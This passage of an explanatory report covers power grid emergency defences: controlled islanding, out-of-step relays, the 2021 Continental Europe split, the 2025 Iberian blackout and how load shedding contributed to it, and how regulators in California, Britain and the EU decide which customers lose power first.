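| 3–4 | 100 MW | 100 MW surplus | 100 MW short | 100 MW |
| 4–5 and 4–6 | 150 MW | 150 MW short, covered by reserve | 150 MW surplus | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 700 MW | 700 MW surplus | 700 MW short | 700 MW |

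The rule that every island must contain load excludes the last split. Minimising interrupted flow means opening line 3–4, which leaves eastern customers without 100 MW. If the aim is instead to minimise load shed, the lines to open are 4–5 and 4–6, and nobody loses power.

The second answer depends on the western reserve. If only 30 MW were available, opening 4–5 and 4–6 would require shedding 120 MW in the west, and line 3–4 would be the better choice under both objectives. The break-even point is 50 MW of reserve, so a controller with an out-of-date reserve figure could easily choose the wrong lines.

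### Why the search is hard, and how methods shrink it

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 nodes between two islands, which is more than 10³⁰. Efficient algorithms can still find the minimum cut between two fixed groups of generators, but the other requirements make the problem hard. In *Doubly Balanced Connected Graph Partitioning*, Soltan, Yannakakis and Zussman (2016) consider whether a network can be split into two connected parts that each have exactly equal supply and demand. They state that this question is strongly NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm answers it efficiently for every large network.

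Accepting a small imbalance makes a split much easier to find. Soltan and colleagues show that if a network stays connected after the loss of any one node, it can always be split into two parts that are each out of balance by at most half the largest surplus or deficit at any node. If that largest figure is 1,000 MW, neither part is out of balance by more than 500 MW. An algorithm can find the split in time proportional to the number of lines. The result leaves out line capacities and the grouping of generators, so it does not solve the operators' problem, but it suggests that insisting on a perfect balance causes much of the difficulty.

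Practical methods shrink the search by fixing the generator groups first, merging nodes that belong together, or replacing the power flow equations with linear ones. The linear equations leave out voltage, which can be a serious omission. Trodden and colleagues describe a 24-node test case in which a linear method isolated one troubled node by opening a cable that produced reactive power. The reactor that normally absorbed this power stayed connected, and voltage at the node fell to 64% of normal, although each island had enough total real and reactive capacity. Their own method, which models voltage approximately, disconnected the reactor along with the cable.

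Cheng and Clark (2026), in *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization*, build a mathematical test of stability into the choice of islands, and also choose which lines to reconnect once the stable islands have settled. They tried the method on linear systems, but real generators are strongly non-linear at wide angles because of the sine in the power equation. Jiang and colleagues split the problem into pieces small enough for today's quantum computers and found the best partition on all eleven test networks, which had between 9 and 300 nodes. Gurobi, a conventional optimisation program, had found the same answers, so the result shows that the method is accurate but not that it has a practical advantage.

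### What operators install

Operators mostly rely on simpler equipment. An out-of-step relay detects a loss of synchronism from measurements at its own substation and opens a line that planners chose in advance. It needs no model of the whole grid and no communication with a control centre.

The usual design tracks the ratio of voltage to current. A short circuit changes this ratio almost instantly, while a power swing changes it gradually, so the relay measures how long the ratio takes to cross between two boundaries. In one typical setting, if the crossing takes longer than about 30 milliseconds, the relay classifies the event as a swing and blocks the distance protection from tripping. If the generators then lose synchronism, a separate function opens the chosen line.

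Blocking and out-of-step tripping are both necessary. *Simplifying PRC-026 Compliance with Practical Solutions* (2019), a paper for relay engineers, warns that blocking alone can make the grid less reliable, because it stops the relays from separating two areas that have already fallen out of step. Separating the areas at a poor location may still be better than leaving them connected.

Planners put the tripping function where they expect supply and demand to match on each side. France, for example, has long divided its network into zones, with relays that trip the lines between them. Relays that detect a loss of synchronism also disconnected Iberia from France during the 2025 blackout. A fixed boundary is easy to test and to agree with neighbours, but the flow across it changes by the hour. The San Onofre scheme shows the risk of splitting the grid without matching load to that flow.

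Some cities are set up to separate from the wider grid as islands. When frequency falls far enough, relays open the lines at the city's edge, and power stations inside it supply hospitals, railways and whatever other load they can carry. The island needs enough generation already running when it forms. Mumbai's did not have enough on 12 October 2020, and the city lost power. *Planning-Stage Assessment of Battery-Supported Regional Islanding* (2026) takes South Australia's boundary as the fixed edge of an island and examines whether the generators and batteries inside could run the region without overloading its internal lines.

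Solar and wind farms are making out-of-step relays less dependable, because their power electronics can make the measured ratio move much faster than spinning generators do. Johansson and colleagues report that the Mexican utility CFE had set its relays to recognise a swing after 8.3 milliseconds, but during one disturbance the ratio crossed between the boundaries in 4.3 milliseconds. The relays misidentified the swing as a short circuit and tripped lines between the north and south of the country. Similar errors were a primary cause of Brazil's 2023 blackout. Johansson and colleagues propose tracking the estimated midpoint voltage instead, and their scheme worked in simulations where the usual design failed. Those simulations had only two or three power sources, so a large meshed grid would be a much harder test.

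### The European split of January 2021

On 8 January 2021, the Continental European power grid split in two unintentionally. South-eastern Europe was exporting heavily to the north-west, because the Balkans had warm weather and an Orthodox holiday while western Europe was cold. Much of this power crossed a coupler joining two sections of the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) explains that the Croatian operator's network model treated the two sections as a single node, so automatic security calculations could not include the loss of the coupler. The operators received several alarms over two hours but judged from their forecasts that the situation was stable.

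The coupler tripped on overload at 14:04:25. Its power shifted to transformers in the substation, which tripped as well, and then to a line in Serbia. When that line tripped, the two regions lost synchronism. Within 20 seconds, distance relays had opened every remaining line between them, from the Romanian-Ukrainian border to the Adriatic.

The split interrupted about 5.8 GW, leaving the north-west short by that amount and the south-east with an equal surplus. Frequency in the south-east rose at 0.3 Hz per second and peaked at 50.6 Hz. In the north-west it fell at only 0.06 Hz per second, because the same imbalance acted on about five times as much stored energy. It reached its lowest point, 49.74 Hz, after about 15 seconds, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) by PSE, the Polish grid operator.

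That was well above the 49 Hz at which relays start to cut off ordinary customers. Reserves helped stop the fall, as did automatic equipment that disconnected industrial customers who had agreed to this by contract. It cut about 1,300 MW of load in France and 400 MW in Italy, together 29% of the shortage. Undersea cables brought in up to 535 MW from the Nordic grid and 60 MW from Britain. In Turkey, on the surplus side, a special protection scheme tripped 975 MW of generation and prevented a local blackout. Operators rejoined the two parts at 15:08.

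CEENERGYNEWS reported that the investigation found operators had handled the 2021 split better than the one in November 2006. They also had an easier task, since the western shortage in 2006 was about 50% larger, even before further generators disconnected. In 2021 the relays happened to split the grid into two parts that could both survive, but no one had chosen that boundary, and the relays might not do the same on a day with heavier exports. ENTSO-E recommended checking whether fast reserves would be enough if a split occurred at higher transfers.

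Six months later, on 24 July 2021, the Iberian grid separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour. This time some customers lost power, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

### Leaving one region to fail

Load shedding leaves a live grid around the customers it cuts off, but islanding can leave a whole region without that support. If the region's island collapses, everyone in it loses power until operators can black-start it, though the other islands may be better off because they were disconnected from it.

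Some methods for splitting a grid explicitly include the expected harm in what they minimise. Cheng and Clark divide a network into stable and unstable islands, assign a cost to each node left in an unstable island, and minimise the sum of these costs and the cost of the lines cut. Trodden and colleagues' method isolates a "troubled region" marked by the operator and minimises the planned load shedding plus the further load that the region is expected to lose.

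Suppose a region with 300 MW of load is unstable and has a 10% chance of bringing down a 5,000 MW grid. Keeping it connected has an expected loss of 500 MW. Cutting it off removes the danger to everyone else but gives the region a 60% chance of collapsing alone, for an expected loss of 180 MW. Splitting the grid therefore lowers the total expected loss, but it raises the chance of a blackout for people in the region from 10% to 60% without benefiting them.

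Once the grid has passed the point of no return, such a split can be defended on the grounds that the region would have gone dark anyway. This defence is much weaker for an early split, which exposes the region to a risk it might have avoided. Choosing when to split therefore partly means choosing how much risk to move from one population to another, although the research treats it almost entirely as a prediction problem.

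A second defence of splitting is that it works as mutual insurance. If every region is equally likely to be cut off, each has good reason to accept a rule that protects the whole grid. But geography makes it fairly easy to predict which regions are likely to be cut off. When the grid splits, a peninsula or a city at the end of a few long lines will nearly always be the small island, and if it usually imports power, it will also be short of supply.

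These arrangements are mostly agreed between grid companies and regulators. The EU's emergency code requires each transmission operator to consult its regulator, distribution companies, large grid users and other operators when it designs a defence plan, but not the residents of a region that the plan might isolate. The French and Italian factories that lost power in 2021 had at least consented under national contracts, though the fault was in Croatia.

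After that split, ENTSO-E recommended that operators check their defence plans, including special protection schemes, for harmful cross-border effects and make sure the plans are coordinated and geographically balanced. That balance would be easier to negotiate before an emergency, when no country knows which side of the next split it will be on.

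## When load shedding fails or makes matters worse

Load shedding works when demand exceeds supply and relays can disconnect the excess in time. Sometimes the grid loses supply faster than the relays can act. In other emergencies, the grid has problems besides a power shortage, and disconnecting customers makes those problems worse. Both happened in Europe in 2025.

### When supply disappears too fast

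On 4 July 2025 a wire broke on a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. The grid withstood losing the line, but a couple of minutes later generation in one part of the system dropped unexpectedly and other lines began to overload. A 220-kilovolt line tripped, followed by the two remaining connections to the area. This left the area as an island with far too little generation. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that the imbalance was too large for automatic load shedding to stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed immediately.

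Jamaica lost its whole grid in a similar way on 5 June 2026. That evening it had 635.9 MW of generation available for 544.3 MW of demand, a reserve of about 17%. Lightning caused several faults around Kingston, and relays that should have isolated one of them failed or acted late. That fault disturbed the whole network long enough to trip generators one after another. The reserve was spare capacity on generators that were already running, so it shrank with every trip. All five stages of under-frequency load shedding operated, but the grid still collapsed at 9:02 p.m., and the last customers did not get power back until 6:34 the next morning.

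The utility, Jamaica Public Service (JPS), concluded in its preliminary report that the grid lost too much generation too quickly for load shedding to stabilise it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Shock to the system* (2026). This doesn't settle whether larger or faster steps would have prevented the collapse. Jamaica Gleaner's *Energy ministry seeks independent review of JPS islandwide shutdown* (2026) summarises the final findings, which concern an unusual fault, slow backup relays and generators that tripped earlier than expected. The summary includes no assessment of the load shedding. In August, Jamaica's energy ministry sought an independent review, which may still settle the question.

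### The half-hour before the Iberian blackout

At noon on 28 April 2025 the Spanish grid was running normally and exporting about 5 GW. At 12:03 its voltages and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, suspects that a faulty controller at a solar plant in Badajoz province caused the swings. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which whole regions of the European grid swung against one another.

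Red Eléctrica's operators responded with measures they had agreed in advance. They reduced exports to France by 1,300 MW in total, began to reduce exports to Portugal, and connected extra lines to tie the grid together more tightly. They also set the direct-current link to export a constant 1,000 MW to France. The oscillations died down, but the extra lines and smaller exports left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts 11 lines that operators switched in and finds that they helped with the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage.

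The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down, to 375 kV in places on a 400 kV network. To raise it, operators disconnected shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. When the voltage climbed again, they had to reconnect the reactors by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators also asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start up.

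Most Spanish solar and wind farms could not help, because they ran at a fixed power factor. This means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they generated, whatever the voltage was. At a power factor of 0.98 the ratio is

Q / P = tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.20

where P is real power and Q is reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr). Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the minute after 12:32:00. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this alone removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. Small rooftop systems began to trip as well, some of them because of high voltage. The homes beneath them then drew more power from the grid.

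### The final 27 seconds

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that had been generating 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage on the nearby 400 kV network rose from 418 kV to 424 kV. Other plants then tripped, and each loss meant less reactive power was absorbed, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. The table is based on Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), except for the time of the French disconnection, which comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

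| Time or frequency | Event | Power lost or cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip | 727 MW of generation |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants trip in several provinces | 834 MW of generation |
| 12:33:19.6 | Imports from France peak, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe | – |
| 49.5 Hz | Relays cut the first pumps, and a gas-fired plant trips | About 2,000 MW of pumping |
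| 49.3 Hz | Relays cut more pumps | 588 MW of pumping |
| 49.0 Hz | Relays start to cut customers | 1,402 MW on the transmission network, plus an unknown amount on distribution networks |
| 48.46 Hz (12:33:21) | Alternating-current lines to France open | – |
| 47.79 Hz | A nuclear unit trips, then five more large units within a second | – |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish mainland grid collapses | – |

ENTSO-E puts the third group of trips at 928 MW. Red Eléctrica estimates about 1,150 MW from the rate of change of frequency, so some plants probably tripped without being recorded.

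### Why cutting load raised the voltage

Motors and many other appliances absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them leaves a surplus. Cutting load can also reduce the current in the lines that supplied it. A high-voltage line produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate, but it consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. If the voltage V is the same at both ends, the consumption is roughly

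Q = X (P / V)²

where X is the line's reactance and P is the power it carries. With P in megawatts, V in kilovolts and X in ohms, the answer comes out in MVAr.

Take a 400 kV line about 200 km long, with a reactance of 60 ohms, that produces 120 MVAr.

| Power carried | Reactive power consumed | Net effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 375 MVAr | Absorbs 255 MVAr |
| 500 MW | 94 MVAr | Supplies 26 MVAr |
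| 250 MW | 23 MVAr | Supplies 97 MVAr |

Cutting 500 MW of load at the far end of a line carrying 1,000 MW would add about 280 MVAr to the reactive power surplus, plus whatever reactive power the disconnected customers had been absorbing. By comparison, the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing only 165 MVAr.

This effect would have helped in Ohio in 2003, where the voltage was too low. Spain had too little power and too much voltage at the same time, so the low frequency was a reason to cut load and the high voltage was a reason to keep it connected. UFLS relays measure only frequency, so they cut load despite the high voltage.

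### How much harm the shedding did

Load shedding came in the second phase of the cascade and did not start it. According to Red Eléctrica's timings, plants generating about 2,000 MW had already tripped, and Iberia had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, before relays disconnected the first pump. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) also distinguishes the initial failures, which were driven by voltage and stayed largely within the peninsula, from the later ones, which were driven by frequency.

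Load shedding may have hastened the collapse. Red Eléctrica lists it sixteenth among eighteen circumstances that led to the blackout, and explains that it spread the overvoltage from the south, where plants were tripping, into the northern half of the country. ENTSO-E's diagram of the causes also includes the loss of reactive absorption by load. It is less clear which generators tripped because of this. The last six large units to fail did so at 47.79 Hz and below, close to the 47.5 Hz at which generators may disconnect to protect themselves, so low frequency could explain their failure at least as well as high voltage.

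Keeping the load connected would almost certainly not have saved the grid. The alternating-current lines from France were bringing in 4,609 MW at their peak, and Iberia lost all of it when they opened. Relays had cut about 3,990 MW of pumps and transmission-connected customers in Spain, some 600 MW less than the lost imports, not counting cuts in Portugal and on Spanish distribution networks. The frequency would have fallen even faster without any shedding, but more shedding would have raised the voltage further and might have tripped more generators, so by then probably no amount of it would have worked.

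There was a better chance to intervene earlier. ENTSO-E's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha report that ENTSO-E's investigators also found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically, such as generators with dynamic voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

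Nobody has measured the shedding's effect precisely, partly because data are missing. Red Eléctrica checked the relays on its own network and found that all those in service had operated at the right frequency and within the required time. But the distribution companies had not told it how much load each step cut, or when. ENTSO-E's investigators also had few recordings from the distribution networks.

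### Where the investigations differ

The investigations disagree more about who should have controlled the voltage than about the load shedding. Red Eléctrica mainly blames the generating companies. It reports that conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that several plants tripped while the transmission voltage was still within limits. PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* lists three problems that the Spanish government's investigation found: too little capacity to control the grid, the oscillations, and the improper disconnection of some plants.

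ENTSO-E's final report of March 2026 accepts that many plants had unsuitable protection settings, but it also criticises how Spain ran its network. Operators switched the reactors by hand, and the rules allowed voltages of up to 435 kV, while the limit in most of Europe is 420 kV. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so they could legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. This weakens part of Red Eléctrica's defence. The 424 kV it recorded after the first trip was within Spanish limits but would have exceeded Portugal's. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in who is blamed, since it runs the grid.

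ENTSO-E's investigators reached much the same view as Red Eléctrica on load shedding. The schemes in both countries activated as designed but were "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature".

The overvoltage in Spain did not count as a violation under the official scale for classifying grid incidents. High voltage has to last more than 30 seconds to count. In Spain, the voltage exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from ENTSO-E's report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026).

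### How the collapse stopped at the French border

The relays on the lines to France detected that Iberia had fallen out of step and opened the lines about two seconds after it did. This left Spain and Portugal on their own, but the connection was of little use to them once they were out of step. The separation worked very well for the rest of Europe. A small area of south-west France had a brief disruption that affected several factories and generators, and no other country there had a significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

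The separation also helped Spain recover. Relays at the Moroccan end had opened the link across the Strait of Gibraltar, so the grids on two sides of the peninsula were still live. Operators used both to re-energise parts of Spain, which mattered because several black-start attempts failed.

The direct-current link to France, by contrast, kept exporting 1,000 MW from the collapsing grid until almost the last moment. Operators had fixed its exports at that level to damp the oscillations, and it had no function for responding to frequency. The exports equalled about a quarter of the 3,990 MW that relays had cut from pumps and large customers to save the same grid. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued in a press release that the setting had not deprived Spain of any European support. This may be true of the flow on the other lines, but in its full report the company acknowledges that the exports added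 1,000 MW to the demand that Iberian generators had to meet. It recommends giving such links frequency control.

Spain had no comparable way to save part of its own grid. Red Eléctrica explains that the Iberian network is too closely meshed for relays to isolate an overvoltage in one region. Nobody could know in advance which substations an overvoltage would affect, so generation and demand might have been badly out of balance in any region that was disconnected.

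### Feeders that also generate

On a sunny day, load shedding can fail because a relay that opens a feeder also cuts off the rooftop solar panels on it. The panels' electronics shut them down when the grid voltage disappears.

Suppose the customers on a feeder use 10 MW and their solar panels generate 12 MW, so the feeder sends 2 MW to the rest of the grid. Disconnecting it leaves those customers without power and makes the shortage 2 MW worse.

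Solar output makes load shedding less effective well before a feeder begins to export, because cutting a feeder with demand D and solar output G relieves the grid by only D − G. The table shows how many feeders, each with 10 MW of demand, would have to be cut to cover a 500 MW shortage.

| Solar output per feeder | Relief per feeder | Feeders to cut | Customers' demand interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
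| 0 | 10 MW | 50 | 500 MW |
| 6 MW | 4 MW | 125 | 1,250 MW |
| 9 MW | 1 MW | 500 | 5,000 MW |
| 12 MW | −2 MW | No number is enough | – |

One remedy is reverse-power blocking, which stops a relay from opening a feeder that is exporting. This prevents the case in the bottom row, but the feeder with 9 MW of solar still draws 1 MW, so it can still be disconnected for very little benefit. Blocking also reduces the load available for shedding, most of all around midday.

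Planners cannot fix this by using average figures, because a UFLS relay may operate at any hour and in any weather. *Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders under high penetration of distributed generation* (2022) treats each feeder's net load as uncertain. In a chance-constrained method, the planner picks enough feeders to reach the target with a chosen probability. The number needed depends heavily on whether the feeders' net loads vary together. Suppose each feeder's net load is normally distributed, with an average of 6 MW and a standard deviation of 3 MW. Ten feeders then provide 60 MW on average. To be 95% sure of 60 MW, the planner needs 13 feeders if they vary independently, but 57 if they all rise and fall together. Real feeders fall somewhere in between, and neighbouring ones tend to vary together because they are under the same clouds.

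Load shedding can also cause voltage collapse in areas that export power. An area that generates 1,100 MW and uses 200 MW can export the other 900 MW over a line with a limit of 1,000 MW. If the voltage sags and relays cut the local load, the area has 1,100 MW to export, which is more than the line can carry. *Voltage Multistability and Pulse Emergency Control for Distribution System* (2014) simulated this on a small network. Shedding load at one point cut the power delivered at another to zero, and it never recovered. The paper recommends changing the settings of under-voltage relays in such places. This evidence comes from a simulation, but the condition it depends on, power flowing backwards through a distribution network, has become much more common since 2014.

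Gaps in the distribution data make it unclear how much generation Spain's relays disconnected along with the load on 28 April. The blackout came just after midday on a sunny day, so the amount may not have been small. ENTSO-E recommends that load-shedding schemes take local generation into account and that operators be able to see power flows on each feeder. UKERC also lists the need to monitor distributed generation among the lessons of the blackout.

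### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Planners of load shedding assume that customers stay connected until a relay cuts them off, but large data centres may not. They have batteries and diesel generators to protect their computers from voltage dips, and they can switch to this backup power in a fraction of a second without telling the grid operator.

On 10 July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, as equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. NERC found that some backup systems counted the dips, switched over after the third within a minute, and stayed off the grid until staff reconnected them by hand. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to lower the voltage. Data centres on the PJM grid, which serves Virginia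 and neighbouring states, disconnected themselves again in 2026.

The grid serving the eastern half of North America is so large that losing 1,500 MW of load barely moved its frequency. The same loss would affect a smaller grid more, such as a 50 Hz grid with 10,000 MW of load, an inertia constant of 4 s and load-shedding steps of 500 MW. If that grid loses 1,000 MW of generation, two steps cover the shortage at about 48.85 Hz. If 1,500 MW of data centres then disconnect because of the voltage dips, the grid has a surplus of 15%. The frequency rises at 0.94 Hz per second and passes 51.5 Hz in less than three seconds unless generators reduce their output. The relays would have cut off 1,000 MW of other customers, even though the data centres' disconnection alone would have more than covered the shortage.

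Load that disconnects before the relays act can also weaken the scheme. If data centres make up 300 MW of a 500 MW step and have already switched to their batteries, the relays cut only 200 MW. In both cases, the relays work correctly, but the plan is based on incorrect assumptions about the load.

The data centres come to little harm when they disconnect, since their computers keep running. That makes them good candidates for planned cuts under curtailment rules, where the operator knows how much load will go and when it will return. The operator knows neither when they disconnect without warning. If the grid already has an overvoltage, losing their load would also raise the voltage further, as load shedding did in Spain.

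### Adapting defence plans to fast voltage changes

ENTSO-E recommends that operators update their defence plans to detect rapid changes in voltage and act on them before the usual measures fail. This takes more than adding another threshold, because a relay that did not cut load when the voltage was high would avoid raising the voltage further but would also let the frequency fall, and generators would trip on low frequency instead.

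It may be better to keep the load shedding and add a remedy for the high voltage. A scheme could, for instance, connect a shunt reactor each time it cuts a block of load. Reactors suit this task because the reactive power they absorb grows with the square of the voltage, so one that absorbs 150 MVAr at 400 kV absorbs about 180 MVAr at 440 kV. The switching would have to be automatic. ENTSO-E recommends automatic control of reactors in any case, and wants renewable plants to respond to voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor. ENTSO-E's recommendations are voluntary, according to Power Magazine.

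Albustami and Taha propose a way to find the danger in advance. For each possible event, including the disconnection of load, their method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time before it would trip. If a relay is about to operate, the method searches for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would prevent it. They tested it on four standard networks and on a 2,000-node system that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that led to a second trip within that short time. All the tests were simulations, but some covered uncertain or missing relay data, which matters because many plants in Spain had settings that differed from what the rules required. The method also identifies the plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion.

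Some blackouts begin with excess voltage rather than a shortage of power. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia's grid was running above its 420 kV limit when all the transformers between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped. Shedding load beforehand would probably have raised the voltage further.

Checking each relay against its specification would not have exposed this kind of weakness, because the transmission relays in Spain met theirs. A fallback is safe only for the failures its designers planned for. Load shedding remains a good response to a sudden shortage of generation, but the plan needs to include a way to check whether a shortage is the only problem before a relay disconnects anyone.

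## Who decides which customers are cut first

Several bodies share the decision about which customers a grid cuts off first. Legislators and regulators decide which kinds of customer deserve protection, standards bodies set how much load to shed and at what grid frequency, system operators write the plans, and distribution companies choose which feeders to disconnect. Most of the people who lose power have no say in these decisions.

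### The chain of authority

California's legislature set the standard in Section 2771 of the California Public Utilities Code, which requires the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to find which customers and uses of electricity "provide the most important public benefits and serve the greatest public need", and to rank all others below them. The CPUC must interpret those words. It considers applications and objections and publishes its reasons, so Californians who disagree with the ranking can argue against those reasons.

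Great Britain divides the decision among more bodies. The energy department decides which kinds of site qualify for protection and sets out the criteria in the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026). Before changing the code, it consults the system operator, network companies, generators and a forum of government and industry. The code mentions no wider public consultation.

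The Grid Code, a separate technical rulebook, sets how much demand the distribution companies must be able to cut and how quickly. An industry panel votes on changes to it, and the regulator, Ofgem, approves or rejects them. In May 2026, all nine panel members backed a new scheme for rotating outages at short notice. Ofgem (2026) approved it on 30 July, some 20 months after the National Energy System Operator (NESO) proposed it. NESO received four responses to the formal consultation, probably because few members of the public would notice a proposal called "Introduction of Demand Control Rotation Protocol within Operating Code 6".

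In an emergency, NESO decides how many blocks of customers to disconnect and when. The distribution companies have already assigned feeders to those blocks, and they choose which substations get under-frequency relays.

Each customer's bill shows their block letter, and the distribution company National Grid publishes the letters by postcode in *Rota Load Disconnection*. The letter V marks protected sites and any neighbours that stay connected because they share a site's wiring, so the data do not distinguish between the two. Only the relevant companies may read the full protocol for the new rotating outages, a restriction Ofgem attributes to security risks. The public gets a redacted summary.

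A site that fails to get protection can ask the energy department to overrule the network company, but the code describes no similar route for a household that objects to its block.

### What European law requires

The European Commission's 2017 emergency code requires a grid operator's defence plan to affect grid users as little as possible, be economically efficient and activate only necessary measures. The plan must also avoid pushing the operator's own grid, or a neighbour's, into an emergency or a blackout.

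These principles don't determine which customers are cut. Suppose an operator has to shed 10 MW and can disconnect either one steelworks or 8,000 homes. Cutting the steelworks affects fewer customers, but cutting the homes may cost less, so either could count as the minimal impact.

The regulation defines "high priority significant grid users" only as significant users with special conditions for disconnection and reconnection. Each transmission operator proposes a list of these users, or principles for drawing one up, unless national law already provides these. The European Commission gives the national regulator, or another body the country has chosen, six months to decide on the proposal. The significant users named in the regulation are mainly larger power stations and sites connected directly to the transmission network. A typical hospital on a distribution feeder does not obviously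 qualify, so its protection probably depends on national rules or the local network company.

The rules for placing under-frequency relays are based almost entirely on electrical criteria. Companies must add no deliberate delay, disconnect as few generators as possible, and limit the risk of overloading lines or causing voltage problems. If a distribution company cannot meet the last two requirements together, the transmission operator uses a joint cost-benefit analysis to decide which one applies.

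Operators may also order manual disconnections to relieve overloads or low voltage, or when help from generators and neighbouring grids cannot cover a shortage. The operator tells each distribution company how much to cut, and the company must obey without undue delay. Within 30 days, the operator must report its reasons and the effects to the regulator. When an operator disconnects a significant grid user to control the frequency, it must also show the report to the users significantly affected. The European Commission did not require this for manual cuts of ordinary demand.

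Anyone may complain to the regulator about an operator's decisions under the regulation. The regulator has two months to rule, or four if it needs more information, and its ruling is binding unless an appeal overturns it. This is a stronger right than most customers have elsewhere, although few of those who have it are likely to know about it.

### The usual order and the reasons for it

Most plans disconnect customers in roughly the same order, but for different reasons at each stage.

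| Turn | Who loses power | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pumps and charging batteries | Little harm, because they can do the same work later |
| Second | Customers with interruptible contracts | Consent, in return for money |
| Third | Ordinary feeders | Engineering convenience |
| Last or never | Hospitals, emergency services, energy facilities | A judgement of harm |

Storage that is drawing power is easy to justify as the first load to shed. European rules require it to switch to generating before relays cut any customers, or to disconnect if it cannot switch in time.

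A customer with an interruptible contract receives a payment or a lower price for agreeing to lose supply when the grid is short. Suppose a factory earns $40,000 a year for each megawatt it offers and loses $5,000 for each megawatt-hour it goes without. It makes money on the contract if interruptions total less than eight hours a year. The factory's managers can judge that risk, but they cannot consent for the shift workers they send home.

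A customer's consent to being cut can also conflict with the judgement of how much harm the cut would do. In *6. Rotating Outage Programs*, a chapter of one of its decisions, the CPUC found that some hospitals and prisons had joined interruptible programmes. They had agreed to be cut early in return for payment, even though the state's own list put them among the last to be cut.

Utilities cut ordinary feeders next because those are the circuits their switches can disconnect. In *4. Curtailment Priorities*, the CPUC considered an objection from ORA, a party to the case, that it was unfair to exempt some non-essential customers just because they shared a circuit with a small hospital. The commission was unconvinced, replying that anyone who shares a circuit with an essential customer gets the same benefit, whether that customer is a hospital or a fire station. This shows that the rule is consistent,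 but sharing a circuit with a fire station doesn't give a house a better claim to electricity.

Britain limits how much other demand is spared because it shares a feeder with a protected site. A site generally qualifies for protection only if it has its own feeder, or if keeping it connected would spare no more than a marginal amount of other demand. A network company can tell a site that fails this test to pay for a separate line or install a generator. A rich institution can therefore get onto the protected list by paying for a line that a poorer one with the same function cannot afford.

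Disconnecting distribution feeders does not cut off very large customers, because they connect directly to the transmission network. The CPUC wanted them included in the rotation where this would not endanger the grid. If one refuses to reduce its demand, the utility must add it to the next group due for disconnection and may install automatic switches at the customer's expense.

### Protected customers in three places

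The table compares the main protected groups. The Texas column is based on the state's utility rules, and the other columns are based on the two governments' lists and on notices from the utility Southern California Edison.

| Group | California | Great Britain | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | All hospitals and licensed nursing facilities | Major hospitals, blood services and some large care homes | Hospitals |
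| Public safety | Police, fire, prisons and national defence | Emergency control rooms, critical police sites, prisons and some defence sites | Police and fire stations |
| Energy | Grid facilities, fuel supply and refineries | Power stations, grid control sites, gas facilities and refineries | Critical gas facilities |
| Water | May request exemption in emergencies | Essential drinking water and sewerage sites | Critical water and wastewater plants |
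| Other industry | Economic loss alone was not enough in a past round of requests | Plants that repeated outages would badly damage | Sites where an outage would endanger life |
| Homes that depend on medical equipment | No general exemption | No exemption | Special status, but no guarantee of supply |

In all three places, hospitals have high priority for staying connected, but people on ventilators at home do not. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* warns British households that even those on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help, would be disconnected when their turn came in the rota. The practical reason is that these customers are spread across thousands of feeders, and exempting all of those feeders would leave too few to cut. Giving each of these customers a battery would be cheaper, but that would have to be decided separately from the disconnection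 plan.

The British list also protects some property. A steel or glass works can qualify if repeated outages would cost it at least 10% of the value of its fixed assets, or if it would need more than 12 hours to restart. It must provide an independent financial assessment. In a severe shortage, the government may order such plants to cut their electricity use to the minimum that prevents damage. If there is too little power even for the protected sites, network companies may use their discretion, giving priority to saving lives and preventing disasters.

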